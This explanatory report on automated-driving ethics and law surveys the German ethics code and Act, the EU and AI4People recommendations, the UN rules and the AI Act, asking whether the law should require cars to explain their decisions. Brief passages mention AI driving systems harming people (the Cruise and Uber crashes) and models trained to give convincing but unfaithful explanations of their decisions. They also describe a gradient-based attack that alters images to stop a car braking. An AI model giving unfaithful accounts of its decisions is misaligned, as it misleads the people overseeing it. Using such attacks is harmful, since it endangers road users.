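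Some value choices, such as the exponent γ, look like technical details. The planner raises the greatest harm to the power γ to keep the term for the worst-off from dominating the others. The researchers determined γ by experiment, and the survey participants did not vote on it. With the survey weights and the harms from the example, the planner would choose path A if γ were 10 and path B if it were 12 (leaving aside the ceiling and responsibility).

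RSS has the same problem with its assumptions about braking. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says that the model permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and argues that where the line between them belongs depends on what a society accepts. The table shows how much the assumptions matter at 20 m/s. The last column gives the number of cars that could pass in an hour if every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the required gap.

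| Assumption | Required gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| Values from the example | 40.4 m | 1,600 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m | 2,720 |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,440 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,030 |

The last row is the safest because it allows for a front car hitting a wall, but it would reduce traffic by more than a third compared with the first row. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues openly accept this trade-off. If the front car brakes harder than the formula assumes, the proof no longer holds, but if the assumption is extreme, normal traffic becomes impossible. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. Regulators could do this without access to the planner's network.

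The Munich tests can't measure the drawbacks of caution in ordinary traffic. With a ceiling of one in 100,000, the combined planner's total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, but with a ceiling ten times stricter it rose to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the simulation, in which other vehicles don't slow down for a hesitant car. The average speed didn't fall as the ceiling got stricter, although he expects a real car would drive more slowly or even stop.

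Making the limit depend on the situation can reduce this drawback. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a safety check that loosens when the driving network's confidence is high and tightens when it is low. In preliminary experiments on the small-scale racing platform F1TENTH, this check allowed lap times as fast as the most permissive fixed check under the conditions the system was designed for. Outside those conditions, it was as safe as the strictest one. However, the car's safety margin now depends partly on how accurately the network's confidence reflects its ability, which a regulator can't determine from the formula.

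## From the German ethics code to binding law

Ethics codes and laws are meant to apply to every maker, whereas a formula in a planner binds only the maker that puts it there. When codes and laws call for transparency, they may require people to publish the principle a car should follow, to record what the car did, or to explain the decision, meaning how the network got from its sensor data to a trajectory. From the German ethics code of 2017 to the UN regulation of 2026, official rules have focused on principles and records. Calls to explain decisions have come mainly from expert groups, whose recommendations are not binding.

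### A code for cars that people program

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people to draw up ethical guidelines for automated driving. A former constitutional judge led the group, which included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017) set out 20 rules, including one that puts human life before property.

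The Commission admitted that this rule could go wrong. A car that spares a person by hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and damage to the wrong property could cut off a city's electricity. The Commission adopted the rule anyway, reasoning that it would reduce harm in most cases and that no car could yet apply a better one.

The rules on choosing between people are stricter. In an unavoidable accident, a car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, or sacrifice one person to save others. Makers may still program cars to reduce the number of injuries in general. The Commission allows this because nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, as with vaccination. That argument no longer works once the car is facing particular people. The members couldn't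 agree on what a car should do when several people are in imminent danger and it can save only some of them.

The Commission wanted the guidance for programming and deploying automated cars to be public and as clear as possible, with an independent body to review it. It also wanted cars to log whether the person or the system was in control, especially during handovers. In Tempe, such a log would have shown that the system was driving, but not that it kept reclassifying the pedestrian. None of the 20 rules requires anyone to explain an individual decision.

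The Commission was more worried about cars that change after their release. It called systems "self-learning" only if they keep improving while in operation, and "learning" if engineers train them during development. By that definition, most driving networks on the road in 2026 are learning systems. The Commission noted that self-learning cars would gradually differ more from one another. It wanted to keep such systems away from safety-critical functions until people could be sure that they judged situations correctly. In 2017 it could imagine them only in minor roles, such as adapting to a driver's style.

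This caution therefore doesn't apply to a network whose parameters stay fixed, however opaque it is. The code's wording also assumes that someone programs the car to accept damage to property, but nobody gives that instruction to a network trained on recorded driving. A maker can add the principle as a formula, as in the Munich planner, or test whether the network's behavior follows it. For example, engineers could run the network through simulated scenes in which it can spare a pedestrian only by hitting a parked car, and count how often it does so.

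### What the Act of 2021 made binding

In July 2021, Germany turned parts of the code into law with its Act on Autonomous Driving. The Act covers cars that drive without a human driver within a specified operating area. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, describe it as the first comprehensive national law on the subject. Lütge had been a member of the Ethics Commission.

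The Act requires an accident-prevention system that gives human life the highest priority when harm is unavoidable. If the car can't avoid endangering someone's life, the system must not take personal characteristics into account. The car must also be able to reach a "risk-minimised state", which means stopping in the safest possible place and switching on its hazard lights.

A car that misjudges the situation can do harm by following this last requirement, as Cruise's robotaxi did when it tried to pull over after hitting a pedestrian.

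The Act also created a role called technical oversight, in which a person must be able to switch off the car's self-driving function remotely and approve certain manoeuvres. If a delivery van blocks the lane, for instance, the car might propose driving around it. The supervisor could judge from the camera images whether this was safe, without knowing how the network had produced the proposal.

Cars must store data such as their location, speed, times of use and surrounding conditions. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority can request these data, particularly to investigate accidents. The Act puts the principles into law, but Kriebitz and colleagues describe no duty to explain how a network reached a decision.

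Even the Act's principles are less precise than the code's. Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car may treat someone crossing illegally differently from someone obeying the law. It is also unclear whether the number of people at risk may affect the car's decision. Kriebitz and colleagues think public institutions should settle such questions, because companies lack the moral legitimacy. They consider this less urgent while the Act applies mainly to public and commercial transport in limited areas.

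### Transparency and the risk of attack

Kriebitz and colleagues also argue that the Act leaves a conflict between transparency and safety unresolved. People are more likely to accept a new technology if they trust the institutions behind it, so companies should publish how safely their cars drive and what kinds of accidents they have. But hackers often rely on publicly available information, so disclosing more may help them attack a car, which could kill people.

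The severity of this conflict depends on what the company discloses and to whom. Crash statistics are of little use to an attacker. A network's parameters are much more useful, because an attacker could compute the derivatives that engineers use for heat maps and use them to search for a small change to an image that would stop the car from braking. A company can avoid most of this risk by publishing the statistics and showing sensitive material only to the authorities.

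People can misuse even a published principle. In *AI4People*, a set of guidelines for the car industry, Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) warn that people might drive more aggressively around automated cars, or step out in front of them, knowing the cars will keep a safe distance. Secrecy would offer little protection, since anyone can learn this by watching the cars.

None of this much affects the explanation of individual decisions. Kriebitz and colleagues are concerned with information that companies have and might withhold, but nobody yet has a detailed account of how a driving network reaches a decision.

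### Explanation as a duty and as a means

A group of 14 independent experts who advised the European Commission on the ethics of automated vehicles in 2020 had already asked for more than the German Act would require. Santoni de Sio (2021), the rapporteur for their report, describes it in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*. The experts' 20 recommendations include auditing the cars' algorithms, making algorithmic decisions less opaque, and ensuring accountability for the cars' behaviour through a "duty to explain".

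The recommendation to reduce opacity appears under data and algorithms, while the duty to explain appears under responsibility. The two could lead to quite different rules. Reducing opacity means changing the system or finding better ways to examine it. A duty to explain falls on people, and a company might fulfil much of it with evidence about its own choices. For example, Uber could have explained why its software delayed braking for a second, even though nobody could explain the wrong labels.

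The AI4People guidelines take a more practical view. Lütge and colleagues treat transparency as a means to other goals, such as privacy and accountability, rather than as a goal in itself. They recommend that makers keep their training data, document how they selected it and trained the system, and install recorders in the cars. They also want independent test centres to carry out regular audits, and suggest that each country consider naming an organisation authorised to examine a car's code and data after a fatal accident.

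Records from before a car's release would provide information that crash recorders don't capture. But Lütge and colleagues go too far in claiming that such measures will make a car's actions explainable afterwards, since even a log as detailed as the one from Tempe can leave a network's error unexplained.

The guidelines are more convincing on discrimination, showing that a car can treat people unequally without anyone planning it. Lütge and colleagues cite a study in which object-detection systems were less likely to detect pedestrians with darker skin. In another study, twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk as passed white ones, and the Black pedestrians waited 32% longer. A network trained on such drivers' behavior could learn to do the same.

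A ban on weighing personal characteristics in an emergency might not cover either problem, because both arise before the car faces any choice between lives. Testing can reveal both problems without an explanation of the network. Engineers can run the same simulated crossing with pedestrians of different skin tones and compare how early the car detects them and brakes. Lütge and colleagues recommend testing for such unfair differences.

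The two documents differ less than their wording suggests, since AI4People also lists a right to explanation among the fundamental rights at stake. The difference matters most when a car has a good safety record but nobody can say why it hit a cyclist. If transparency is only a means, the safety record may be enough, provided it lets a court decide who is responsible. A company with a duty to explain would still owe the cyclist a reason for the collision.

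### The UN rules and the safety case

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules with the same technical requirements. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It covers the approval of cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The second is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. UNECE records that 12 parties, counting the EU as one, voted for the global regulation, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

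Even after adoption, individual countries still have to grant approvals before driverless cars can go on the road, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The 1958 agreement normally gives countries six months to object to a new regulation, so No. 185 would take effect around the turn of the year. The guidance on interpreting the rules was also unfinished in the summer of 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that officials expected to restructure for a meeting in mid-September.

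The rules rely less on fixed tests with a pass mark than on the maker's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service and its safety case, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For the cyclist between the parked vans, part of one might look like this (the example is invented):

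- **Claim:** The car poses no unreasonable risk to cyclists who ride out from between parked vehicles.
- **Argument:** It slows down where parked vehicles block its view, it detects cyclists as soon as they become visible, and a separate check brakes if the planner doesn't.
- **Evidence:** The maker provides results from simulations, track tests and road driving, as well as tests with the separate check switched off.

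Suppose the maker runs 3,000 simulated scenes and the car never has a collision that a competent driver would have avoided. If p is the true rate of such collisions, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the maker can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

The calculation doesn't require knowing how the network works, but it assumes that the scenes are independent and a fair sample of what happens on real roads. If the simulator shows every cyclist upright and in good light, 3,000 runs won't reveal much about how the system handles a child on a scooter at dusk. A late amendment listed by UNECE therefore requires makers to document what each simulation tool covers and its limits. They must also describe how the system responds to failures, for instance by switching to a backup.

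The safety case must be transparent to the authority that assesses it. It can explain why the maker believes the car is safe, and a good one may include evidence from inside the network. But the maker writes the argument and supplies much of the evidence, so the authority faces some of the same difficulties as the investigators who relied on Uber and Cruise for data. Makers must also report serious events after the car goes on sale, and this monitoring provides a further check.

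The German code and the UN rules also set different safety standards. The Ethics Commission wanted automated driving to cause less harm than human driving, while the UN rules require a car to be at least as safe as an attentive and competent human driver. The German standard is easier to meet because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. If, hypothetically, human drivers caused 10 serious injuries per 100 million kilometres on average, and attentive and competent ones caused 6, a car that caused 8 would meet the German standard but not the UN one.

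Because people can read such standards, they can dispute them without understanding a neural network. In May 2026, UN experts considered a proposal from Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of other road users. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. The German code had already ranked harm to animals below harm to people, but harm to highly developed animals above ordinary property damage.

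### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains duties of transparency and explanation that the vehicle rules lack. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. When the Act was still a proposal, Kriebitz and colleagues expected lawmakers and courts to draw on it to fill the gaps in the German law.

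But neither article applies directly to driving systems. Under Article 2, almost none of the Act applies to AI in products covered by certain EU product laws, including the law on approving motor vehicles. The Act amends those product laws so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules under them. These requirements include transparency and record-keeping, but taking them into account is a weaker obligation than applying them. The right to an explanation also covers only uses on a separate list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, which doesn't include driving a car.

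A binding duty to explain a car's decisions would therefore have to come mainly from vehicle law. UN regulations also matter because the EU builds them into its own approval system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025).

### Whether the law should require explanations

Regulating by principles and safety evidence lets officials apply the same standard to any design. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes the UN approach as technology-neutral and based on performance. A law that required every decision to pass through readable concepts would rule out most end-to-end systems, even if they were safer. The German code also gives a reason not to demand too much, because it accepts unavoidable remaining risks if automated driving reduces harm overall and adds that introducing such cars may even be an ethical duty. If a car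 would halve the number of serious injuries, keeping it off the road until someone can explain its decisions would lead to avoidable injuries and deaths.

The opposing view is that the law should require cars to be designed so that their decisions can be explained, because an explanation affects people's rights and obligations. Whether anyone can show why a car failed may determine who pays for the damage, what the maker has to repair and whether an authority withdraws its approval. Supporters want the law to push makers to develop explainable cars, even before engineers know how to build them. They also want it to oblige companies to share explanations with others who need them.

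Court cases provide the best support for this position. *Explanations for Lawyers* stresses the role of civil lawsuits in getting justice for victims, and aims to identify the explanations that lawyers need when much of a system's decision-making is hidden. Suppose the cyclist is injured and sues. The maker could show that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but this wouldn't settle whether a defect caused this crash. The cyclist's lawyer would need the car's data and help from someone who can interpret it.

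The lawyer might still not need an account of the network's inner workings. The Ethics Commission compared automated driving with airbags, whose makers aren't liable for a death if they did everything that could reasonably be expected of them. A court can often judge whether a maker did so from design documents and test results, as the NTSB did with Uber. Lawmakers could also require courts to presume that the car was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The lack of an explanation would then put the maker at a disadvantage, which would give it a reason to look for one.

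Explanations are also useful before any crash, because safety evidence can be misleading. An authority that looked only at results would have had little reason to test how the planner that Motzkus and Bernhard studied behaves at a red light without other cars, or how the robotaxi with CW-Net drives without its backup system. A law could therefore require makers to look for such weaknesses with explanation methods and report what they find in the safety case.

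A general duty to explain would be much harder to enforce. Researchers at the University of York consider existing rules, such as the "right to explanation" in EU data protection law, too general for automated driving. A maker could respond to a vague duty by training a model to write a convincing sentence for every decision, whether or not the sentence reflected how the decision was made.

The York researchers also quote a recommendation from Britain's National Physical Laboratory that is closer to a workable rule. It would require that people be able to question a driving system after an incident, that the system's decisions be explainable, and that the car store key data from before, during and after an accident. Lawmakers could also require makers to test whether each explanation is faithful by editing the recorded data and replaying it.

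Such a test would work for an end-to-end system without changing the network, but the maker would need the exact software version and all the sensor data the network had received. A recorder that stored only camera images from the seconds around a crash might not be enough for a car that also relied on lidar.
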